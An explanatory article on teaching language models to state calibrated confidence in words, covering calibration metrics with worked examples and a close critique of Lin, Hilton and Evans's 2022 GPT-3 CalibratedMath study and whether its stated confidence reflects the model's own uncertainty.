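# Teaching language models to state calibrated confidence in words

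## What it means for stated confidence to be calibrated

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It can answer a factual question and, on request, say how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "highly likely". This estimate is the model's stated confidence. People can use it to decide which answers to check before acting on them. Software that passes one model's output to another can use it to decide whether to continue, stop or ask a person.

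Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra and states 70% confidence. The answer is right, but a single answer can't show whether the 70% was accurate, because it can only be right or wrong. Testing the figure requires collecting many answers given with 70% confidence and counting how many are right. If 70 in every 100 are right, the figure was accurate. If only 50 are right, the model was overconfident, and if 90 are, it was underconfident.

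Work on language models mostly takes its formal definition from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the answer is right | the confidence is p) = p

where the vertical bar means "given that". Out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, then, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues studied programs that classify images and documents, and they found that accuracy and calibration can come apart. On one standard set of images, the average confidence of an old 5-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network classified more of the images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

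Calibration is a property of a set of answers to a particular set of questions. A model can be calibrated on trivia and poorly calibrated on algebra, so a claim that it is calibrated means little unless we know which questions it answered.

### Three sources of confidence

The definition works for any number between 0 and 1, and researchers get that number from a language model in three main ways.

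Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses when asked how sure it is. Asking works with any model that produces text, and it is the only one of the three methods that an ordinary user is likely to meet. If the model answers with a phrase, the phrase must be translated into a number before its calibration can be checked, and people differ over the translation. In the University of Illinois survey *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of respondents placed "likely" between 65% and 75% and "highly likely" between 80% and 95%. Percentages avoid that step, but with both phrases and percentages, the cause of poor calibration can be unclear. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the model may have no usable information about its own uncertainty, or may have the information and put it into words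 badly.

The second source is the model's token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

Pr(answer | question) = Pr(token 1 | question) × Pr(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score low. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which does not shrink merely because an answer is long.

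The product above is the probability of a string, meaning one exact sequence of words, but a user wants the probability of a claim. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", an example from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). If these wordings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, the model puts 95% on Paris, yet no single wording gets more than 40%. For a short answer, one can sometimes list the paraphrases and add up their probabilities. For a complicated claim, there are too many paraphrases to list, and it is hard to say what counts as one. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives this difficulty as one reason for training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to state its confidence.

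Questions with several right answers cause a similar problem. A model asked to name any prime number below 208 may spread its probability over dozens of primes, so each has a low token probability even though any of them would be correct.

Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the paraphrase problem because the whole answer is one letter. Researchers can make an open question more like this by showing the model a proposed answer, asking if it is correct, and reading the probability of the single token "True". This measure is called P(True), and Lin and colleagues call their trained version the indirect logit.

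Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. As a result, the same answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20, the change of prompt also changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the smaller calibration error. A claim that one is better calibrated than the other is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the prompt.

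To measure answer frequency, the third source, a researcher asks the model the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven replies out of ten mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 70%. This share estimates the total probability of every string that means "Paris", which is hard to compute directly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, drew ten samples per question and used a language model to judge which differently worded answers were equivalent. With ten samples, the method requires ten answers instead of one and gives confidence only in steps of ten points. Any mistake in the grouping can distort the confidence, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time still gets a frequency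 of 100%.

The three can disagree about a single answer, and a model with good token probabilities can still write poor percentages.

### Scoring ten answers

To compare sources or models, researchers need a single measure of how good a set of confidences is. The three most common measures require only the confidence for each answer and whether the answer was right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, follows the definition of calibration most closely. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

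ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

with the sum running over the bins. Zero is best.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence c and its outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Here too zero is best, but a system reaches it only by putting 100% on every right answer and 0% on every wrong one.

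AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = Pr(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ Pr(the two are equal)

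A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong completely, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Suppose three systems answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. System A states 90% confidence every time. System B states 60% every time. System C states 80% for five answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right.

| System | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
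|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

System A is overconfident because all its answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6. System B has a perfect ECE, but it gives every answer 60% confidence, so a user can't tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones. System C has the same ECE as B but is much more useful. A user with time to check only five answers should check those marked 40%, which include three of the four errors.

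Pairing each of C's six right answers with each of its four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. In 12 of them, the right answer has 80% confidence and the wrong one 40%. In 2 the order is reversed, and in the other 10 the two are tied. A tie counts as half a win, so C's AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

A model that states the overall accuracy of 0.6 on every question gets a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, as B does. A's score is 0.09 higher than B's, the square of its 30-point overconfidence. C's score is 0.04 lower, because C divides the questions into one group that is 20 points more accurate than average and another that is 20 points less accurate. The Brier score mixes calibration with what Lin and colleagues, following earlier work, call sharpness, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have a score well above zero.

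B can achieve a perfect ECE without any information about the individual questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general method, which is to state the overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer. Tian and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. A low ECE can therefore be almost no evidence that a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, which is why *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after reasoning, also reports AUROC and the Brier score.

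AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on ranking. If each of C's figures were 15 points higher, so that it stated 95% and 55%, its AUROC would stay at 0.71 while its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.15. Its Brier score would rise only to about 0.22, still better than B's. Someone who judged by ECE alone would choose B over this inflated version of C, which would be a mistake for most purposes.

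ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a system gets two of five answers right at 80% confidence and four of five right at 40%, so it is less accurate when it is more confident. If all ten answers go in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6, and the ECE is zero. If each confidence level has its own bin, the ECE is 0.40. Lin and colleagues used a related measure, mean absolute deviation, in which every bin holds the same number of answers, so its values are not strictly comparable with ECE values.

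Small samples push ECE upwards. A model that is right 60% of the time will get exactly six answers right in only about a quarter of ten-question tests. In the rest, a constant stated confidence of 60% will show some error through chance alone. Ten answers can therefore illustrate how ECE is calculated, but they are far too few to judge a model.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this property to build a reward for training, but it matters for measurement too, because it removes any gain from shading the number. Let the true chance that an answer is right be p and let the model state q. The expected Brier score is

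p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what the model states. The squared term before it is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability.

If a score uses the plain distance between confidence and outcome instead of the squared distance, a model can improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. When an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected distance is 0.42 for a model that reports 70% and 0.30 for one that reports 100%, and lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) has a different flaw, which is that a forecaster who knows some answers are nearly certain and others are guesses can still get a perfect result by stating the average probability of being correct for all of them.

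The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 100%. The Brier score's penalty for one answer is at most 1.

### Post-training and distribution shift

A language model first learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training is the training that follows, including training on instructions and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards replies that people prefer. The first stage tends to favour calibrated probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model that put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time could improve its predictions simply by lowering the figure, and that training should make such an easy improvement. Tian and colleagues note that RLHF instead encourages a model to concentrate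 probability on the preferred answer. When Nakkiran and colleagues tested answer frequency in models of many sizes, those without post-training were reliably calibrated as long as they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but the post-trained versions were not.

Distribution shift is a difference between the questions a model was trained on and those it is tested on. If System B had learned its constant 60% from the ten questions above and then got only three in ten right on a harder set, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.30, even though it still stated 60% every time. A model may be well calibrated on familiar questions only because it learned how hard they were, so Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on one kind of arithmetic and tested it on others.

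Their study had forerunners. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen showed that GPT-3 could attach expressions of uncertainty to its answers to simple trivia questions when the prompt contained instructions and a few examples. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues trained a separate predictor to estimate whether the chatbot BlenderBot's answers were right. They used its estimates to set how confident the replies sounded. This raised the share of confident answers that were correct from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly by making confident answers much rarer.

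## Training GPT-3 to attach a confidence to its arithmetic answers

Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of the University of Oxford and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI released their study in May 2022. They trained the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to answer arithmetic questions and write a confidence after each answer. They wanted to make models more honest. In TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022), Hilton said there would always be things that models don't know for sure, so a model can convey its knowledge faithfully only if it also conveys its uncertainty.

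The researchers scored only the confidence. They used the same answers in every experiment, all produced by GPT-3 before the training, so better arithmetic could not improve the scores.

In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no model had previously expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. The abstract of the journal version, also published in 2022, omits this claim. Mielke and colleagues had already matched a chatbot's expressions of doubt to its accuracy, but they used a separate predictor, whereas GPT-3 had to produce the confidence itself.

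### The CalibratedMath test

The questions come from CalibratedMath, a test suite built for the study. It has 21 arithmetic tasks, and a program generates the questions and their answers. Most tasks are divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format ("1000" or "1,000"). Addition has 24 sub-tasks.

| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What comes next: 4, 14, 24, 34? |
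| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is the remainder when 515 is divided by 8? |
| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100. |

In the main experiment, GPT-3 trained on Add-subtract and then faced the other two groups.

Arithmetic suited this work because GPT-3's strengths differed so much from people's. GPT-3 learned from text in which people often say how sure they are. A model could appear calibrated by copying those statements if it found the same questions hard as a typical person does. GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7, where confidence copied from people would be far too high.

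GPT-3's accuracy also fell steeply as the numbers grew. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists its scores on questions asked without worked examples in the prompt, which is also how Lin and colleagues asked theirs. GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right, 34.2% of three-digit additions and 0.65% of five-digit additions. It did better at three-digit subtraction, getting 48.3% right. Worked examples raised these scores considerably. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reports 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition with examples. The right confidence for an answer therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the arithmetic problem.

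A test like this needs a model that gets some sub-tasks right and others wrong. Lin and colleagues found smaller models so weak that stating 0% every time would have been reasonably well calibrated. Newer models are too accurate on easy sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction, so stating 100% every time would do well. With longer numbers, some questions can still be much harder than others if the model has little room to reason. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives GPT-5's accuracy in matching the first 15 significant digits of a result. With maximal reasoning, it was 98.4% for addition and 97.8% for multiplication, but with minimal reasoning it fell to 76.6% and 14.2%.

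The test questions differed from the training questions in both content and difficulty. The Add-subtract questions used for training have one right answer each, while the Multi-answer test questions have several and involve new ideas such as prime numbers. GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer, so a model that had only learned how often GPT-3 was right in training would be badly underconfident on Multi-answer. The Multiply-divide test questions also have new content but were only slightly harder for GPT-3 than Add-subtract.

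### From sub-task accuracy to labels

Supervised training requires examples with the desired output filled in, and nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer from GPT-3 is right. Lin and colleagues used its accuracy on similar questions instead:

1. They drew 100 random questions from each Add-subtract sub-task.
2. They took GPT-3's greedy answer to each question, meaning the answer it gives when it always writes the most probable next token.
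3. They counted how many of the 100 answers were right.
4. They attached that count, as a percentage, to all 100 answers.
5. They trained GPT-3 to write the percentage when shown a question and its answer.

With 109 sub-tasks this gives 10,900 examples, which the researchers describe as about 10,000.

One training example is "What is 7 less than 58?", which GPT-3 answered correctly with 51. Its confidence label is 44%, because GPT-3 got 44 of the 100 questions in that sub-task right. All 100 answers have this label, including the 56 wrong ones. Elsewhere in the training set, the right answer 952 − 55 = 897 has the label 61%, and the wrong answer 6 + 5 + 7 = 17 has the label 36%. The labels are also slightly uncertain. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 44% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so another random sample of questions could easily have produced a label of 40% or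 48%.

Using GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task as the label trains it to write that figure as its confidence. Labeling every right answer 100% and every wrong answer 0% could fail to do this. Suppose GPT-3 answers 44 of 100 questions in a sub-task correctly and has no information that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. Ordinary supervised training on the 100% and 0% labels would teach it to give "100%" a probability of 0.44 and "0%" a probability of 0.56. Greedy decoding picks the more probable text, so the model would write "0%" after every answer. The correct figure of 44% would appear only in its token probabilities, not in its output.

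Right-or-wrong labels do work for the indirect logit, the trained form of P(True). Lin and colleagues used the same questions and answers but trained GPT-3 to write "True" after right answers and "False" after wrong ones. They then read off the probability of "True", which should settle near 0.44 in this example. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score and therefore a proper scoring rule. Hilton told TechTalks that optimizing such a rule is the way to make a model represent its true uncertainty, but that models do not normally learn to state confidence this way. For stated confidence, he and his co-authors considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled than supervised training, but supervised training was easier to run on OpenAI's service.

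### The cost of giving a whole sub-task one label

A model that reproduced the labels exactly would be almost perfectly calibrated on Add-subtract. Within a sub-task, though, it would be no more useful than System B, and it could rank answers only by telling sub-tasks apart. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which might get a low label merely because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

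Training on these labels can penalize a model for correctly judging which of its answers are right. Suppose a sub-task has two questions and GPT-3 answers one correctly, so both answers have the label 50%. A model that states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has a Brier score of 0, the best possible, but the training pushes both figures towards 50%, which would give a score of 0.25.

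During training, the model kept fitting the labels more closely, but its Brier score on the training questions stopped improving and sometimes got worse. The researchers therefore stopped after about 2,700 examples, roughly a quarter of the set. They chose the stopping point using only the training questions.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, object that group accuracy is a good substitute for the confidence in a single answer only if the questions in the group are equivalent. They show that supervised training can do without such labels. At the point where the model is about to write its percentage, they take the probability qᵢ that it will write i%, for every i from 0 to 100, and compute

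loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the expected Brier score of the percentage that the model would write. If a model can't tell the 44 right answers from the 56 wrong ones, the loss is lowest when it always writes 44%, which is also the label that Lin and colleagues would give. If it can partly tell them apart, it can lower the loss by writing higher percentages for answers that are more likely to be right.

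Li and colleagues trained three open models this way on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and tested them on that set and four others. The average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5 7B remained poorly calibrated, with its average ECE falling only from 0.378 to 0.287, so a better training loss doesn't guarantee good calibration.

Group labels also have an advantage, because an average over similar questions is a steadier guide to a probability than a single outcome. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, extended the method to questions without ready-made categories. They grouped questions automatically by similarity of meaning, computed a language model's accuracy in each group, and trained a second, smaller model to predict that accuracy from a question and its answer. They report that this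 gave better calibration overall than training the second model to predict whether each answer was right.

Another option is to build the label from repeated answers to the same question. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers per question, measured how often each answer came up, and adjusted those frequencies to match accuracy. They then trained models to state the result as their confidence. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the AUROC of Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence was 0.74 after this training, compared with 0.55 when they only prompted the model for a confidence, but its accuracy was 53% instead of 61%. Lin and colleagues avoided this side effect by keeping GPT-3's original answers.

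*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* combines the two kinds of information:

label = λ × (success rate on the question) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong)

With the paper's default of λ = 0.5, if a model answers a question correctly in 44% of attempts, each right answer gets a label of 72% and each wrong one gets 22%. The labels still average 44% across all attempts. The paper uses them to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

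### Names in place of confidence words

GPT-3 also learned to express its confidence in five categories instead of percentages, with each category covering 20 percentage points. The researchers first tried the labels "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". With these labels, every answer from the sub-task with 44% accuracy would be "medium", which covers 40% to 60%, and would be scored as 50%, the midpoint.

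They then replaced the five words with "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom". Performance was very slightly better, so they used the names in all their experiments with words.

The difference is too small to show that names are preferable, but it does affect how to read the study's title, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. In the word version, GPT-3 learned a code of five tokens, each tied to a range of accuracy. It did not have to know that "highest" means more confident than "high". A reader would need a key to understand "Confidence: sam" but not "44%", so the percentages are closer to ordinary language.

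Hager and colleagues likewise call their choice of tokens arbitrary, but say they chose phrases such as "very high confidence" because people can easily interpret them. Li and colleagues tested the ordinary meaning of confidence words more directly by training models to state confidence as percentages, then asking them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The trained models ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the untrained versions did, though slightly less well than when they used percentages. That result depends on a link between percentages and ordinary words, which an experiment with arbitrary names cannot test.

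### Results on new kinds of question

Lin and colleagues compared stated numbers with the indirect logit, the answer logit and a constant. The answer logit, their name for the token probability of the answer itself, requires no training. The constant is the single confidence with the best Brier score on the training questions. That value has to be the average accuracy on those questions, and they describe it that way in *CalibratedMath*, the code they released with the study.

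The scores below are percentages, and lower is better. MSE (mean squared error) is the Brier score, and MAD (mean absolute deviation) is related to ECE. The last row shows the version with five names.

| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
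| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Stated "words" (names) | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |

On Multi-answer, stated numbers did clearly better on both measures. They were still underconfident, since GPT-3 was right more often on these questions than on the training questions. In slides about the study, Lin and colleagues show the trained model being asked for any number smaller than 621 and answering 518 with 45% confidence. Because the answer is correct, the squared error is 0.30.

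One can work out from the constant's scores how much of this success came from setting the general level of confidence correctly. For a constant, MAD is the gap between the stated figure and the accuracy p, and the Brier score is the square of that gap plus p(1 − p). Solving for p gives an average accuracy of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide, and both calculations put the constant at about 26%. Someone who knew only the average accuracy on Multi-answer could therefore have scored 24.4 by stating 58% every time. Stated numbers scored 22.0, only a little better, but they did so despite being about 16 points off on average, so they must also have separated easier questions from harder ones.

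The comparison on Multi-answer was unfair to the other two methods. The answer logit tends to be low whenever a question has many right answers, so its poor score was predictable. The indirect logit doesn't have this problem, but the researchers think it overfitted to the training questions. When they trained the model to state numbers, they could stop early because the Brier score and the fit to the labels had begun to diverge. The indirect logit is trained directly on whether answers are right or wrong, so its training set showed no such divergence. The large gap between stated numbers (22.0) and the indirect logit (33.7) may therefore reflect the training procedure as well as how the model expresses confidence.

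The Multiply-divide results are less favourable to stated numbers. Their MSE of 15.5 is practically the same as the constant's 15.3, and their MAD is more than twice as high. Lin and colleagues point out that the constant should do well here, because Multiply-divide is nearly as hard for GPT-3 as Add-subtract. That explains the constant's low MAD, but not why stated numbers didn't have a lower MSE. A model with useful information about individual questions should be able to achieve a lower MSE than the constant, as both logit methods did. The answer logit had an MSE of 10.4 without any training, so GPT-3's token probabilities carried information about which answers were right that its stated numbers did not convey.

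The researchers' conclusion that stated confidence "generalizes well to both eval sets" is therefore too generous for confidence stated in numbers. It fits the version with five confidence words better. Words had a lower MSE than the constant baseline on both sets, although, like numbers, they did worse than both logit methods on Multiply-divide. Lin and colleagues also say that numbers and words perform similarly, but the MSE for numbers was 7 points lower on Multi-answer, and the MSE for words was nearly 3 points lower on Multiply-divide. Part of the difference on Multi-answer comes from words having only five levels. When the researchers averaged over the categories, weighting each by its token probability, the MSE for words on that set fell from 29.0 to 26.0. The same averaging lowered the MSE for numbers only from 22.0 to 21.5.

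### Training on Multiply-divide instead

Lin and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and testing it on Add-subtract and Multi-answer.

| Method | Add-subtract MSE | Add-subtract MAD | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated numbers | 17.0 | 9.9 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Stated "words" (names) | 16.4 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 30.2 |
| Answer logit | 15.5 | 14.3 | 37.4 | 33.7 |
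| Indirect logit | 17.3 | 15.0 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Constant | 20.1 | 8.5 | 40.1 | 39.5 |

The Add-subtract columns contain some of the study's better evidence that stated confidence carries over to new operations. Both stated versions had a lower MSE than the constant baseline, which scored 20.1, and than the score of about 19 that would come from always stating GPT-3's true average accuracy on Add-subtract. The answer logit had the lowest MSE, but the stated versions were better calibrated by MAD.

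On Multi-answer, the advantage of stated numbers nearly disappeared. Their MSE rose from 22.0 to 36.3, only about a point better than the answer logit's, and their MAD of 40.7 was slightly worse than the constant baseline's. The test questions were the same as in the main experiment, so the good result there depended heavily on the training set.

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the labels. GPT-3 did so badly on Multiply-divide that labels above 50% were rare, while most Multi-answer tasks required them. They also found signs that the trained model would write a percentage only if that exact figure had been a label in training, however easy the question. GPT-3 seems to have learned a set of labels instead of a continuous scale from 0 to 100.

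A more even spread of labels might reduce this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a similar imbalance in its data, where 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1 before correction. It corrects this by drawing an equal number of training examples for each label value, so that a model practises writing low, middling and high confidences equally often.

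## Whether the trained GPT-3 reported its own uncertainty

Calibration scores show how well GPT-3's stated confidence matched its accuracy, but not where the confidence came from. Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 already represented some of its uncertainty internally and that the training taught it to express that uncertainty in words. If they are right, the training made the model more honest as well as better calibrated.

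Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, without misrepresenting any of it. In their slides, they define an honest model more briefly as one that says something if and only if it believes it. They distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. A model that firmly believes a falsehood and states 95% confidence in it is honest but wrong. They care about honesty because people could act on what an honest model told them about a mistaken or malign internal state. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lin, Hilton and Evans connect the study with Eliciting Latent Knowledge, an Alignment Research Center project on getting models to report what they know.

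Lin and colleagues concede that good calibration does not prove honesty. A model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, as a television presenter can read out a good forecaster's chances of rain without having a view of the weather. They think such imitation is unlikely in a model that is calibrated on diverse questions. But their questions were all short arithmetic problems, and they acknowledge that content and format changed little between training and testing.

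GPT-3 was trained on labels showing how often it answered each kind of question correctly, which anyone could find out by marking its answers. It might have learned which kinds of question had low labels and extended the pattern to similar ones, without drawing on any uncertainty of its own. Lin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations of their results, then looked for signs that GPT-3 had the relevant information before this training.

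### Copying the token probabilities

Lin and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that GPT-3 did not simply learn to write out the token probability of its answer. Stated confidence did better than token probability on Multi-answer, a test set of questions with several right answers. On Multiply-divide, the two methods' mean squared errors (MSE) were only moderately correlated across sub-tasks.

This rules out exact copying of the token probabilities, which would have produced identical errors everywhere, but GPT-3 could still be copying them with an adjustment. For example, if GPT-3 gives its answers a token probability of 80% in a sub-task where it is right 40% of the time, and has learned to state half the token probability, then stating 40% lowers the MSE from 0.40 to 0.24 without adding any information.

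Correlated errors are also hard to interpret because both methods are tested on the same questions. Any method that gives low confidence on a sub-task GPT-3 almost always fails tends to have a low MSE there, and a higher one where GPT-3 is right half the time. Two unrelated methods could therefore have correlated errors. A more direct test would check whether stated confidence helps to predict which answers are right once token probability is taken into account. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) ran this test on four newer models and found that stated confidence added very little. It predicted whether a model would later keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Those models had no special training in stating confidence, so the result does not settle what GPT-3 learned.

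### Judging difficulty from the question

A model could also guess that questions with longer numbers are harder. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, on the same Add-subtract labels as GPT-3. Its features were the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

They compared it with stated confidence and with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal representation of a text. The scores are percentages, and lower scores are better. MAD measures calibration error.

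| Method | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated "words" (names) | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Stated numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |

The paper's own comparison has only the top three rows. Its label for the top row, "verbalized probability", doesn't specify the version, but the scores match the one that used five names in place of confidence words. The paper's main results use stated numbers instead. With numbers, the MSE lead over the regression grows on Multi-answer and shrinks on Multiply-divide. On Multiply-divide, the regression has a slightly lower MAD than the stated numbers, and the probe does better than them on both measures.

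On Multi-answer, the names beat the regression by only 0.7 points of MSE. Their lead in MAD is larger, at 7.2 points, but this may mean only that the names were closer to the right general level of confidence. MSE is the sum of a part due to poor calibration, which is at least the square of the MAD, and a remainder that shrinks as confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. The regression's MAD of 0.312 squares to 0.097, or 9.7 on the table's scale, so its remainder is at most about 20.0. By the same calculation, the remainder is at most 23.2 for the names and 24.4 for a method that states one constant figure. A few surface features therefore separated many of the easier Multi-answer questions from the harder ones, perhaps as well as GPT-3 did with names.

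The evidence against heuristics is stronger on Multiply-divide, where the remainder is at most 11.6 for the names and 14.3 for the regression, compared with 14.6 for a constant. But the regression's training questions included no multiplication or division, so it could not learn how hard those operations are for GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text by people who find long multiplication harder than addition, and a rule such as "multiplication is hard" could have helped it without any knowledge of its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues fairly claim only that the heuristics they tested cannot fully explain the results.

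### Information present before the training

The researchers argue that GPT-3 had useful information about its answers before they trained it. They used OpenAI's embedding service to convert each question, together with GPT-3's answer, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the text's meaning. A trained projection of these embeddings onto two dimensions separated right and wrong answers on Multiply-divide reasonably well. The linear probe in the table used the same embeddings to predict whether each answer was right. Its MSE was lower than the constant baseline's on both test sets, by 2.9 points on Multi-answer and 1.3 on Multiply-divide.

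The embeddings came from a different version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had tuned to recognize texts with similar meanings. Lin and colleagues expected the original model to give similar results but did not test this. Even if the original model gave similar results, finding information in it would not show that its stated confidence depends on that information. The embeddings may also mainly represent the type of question, which would help predict errors without recording GPT-3's uncertainty.

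In a second experiment, the researchers put examples in GPT-3's prompt instead of training it. For each test question, they drew between 1 and 50 random Add-subtract examples, each with a question, an answer and a confidence. They drew new examples each time because GPT-3 tended to copy the most recent example when the set was fixed. They also averaged the confidence over the five most probable tokens instead of using the single confidence GPT-3 would write.

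GPT-3 was poorly calibrated with few examples, began to improve at 25, and with 50 came close to the version trained on about 2,700. Lin and colleagues argue that 50 examples cover too few kinds of question to teach GPT-3 new features that would generalize reliably to both test sets. They think GPT-3 instead learns from the examples which of its existing features to use. That is plausible, but those features could still concern the question rather than the model's own uncertainty. Fifty examples may also be enough for GPT-3 to learn roughly how accurate its answers are and to state lower confidence when the numbers are longer.

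In their slides, the researchers answer "Maybe" to whether the trained model uses features that GPT-3 already had. In the paper, they go further and say the evidence supports the claim that GPT-3 expresses its own existing uncertainty, but "Maybe" fits the experiments better.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

If a model has private information about its uncertainty, it should predict its own errors better than another model trained on the same data about it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls such information privileged access. The standard test trains both models on that data and compares their predictions. Lin and colleagues did not run this test, although they did train a very weak second model, a logistic regression, to predict GPT-3's errors.

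Evans later co-wrote *Looking Inward* (2024), which used the test on a different task. Each model predicted its own responses to hypothetical questions better than a second model trained on the same facts about the first. That result is evidence that models have privileged access to some facts about their own behaviour, but it does not show that they have such access to whether their answers are right.

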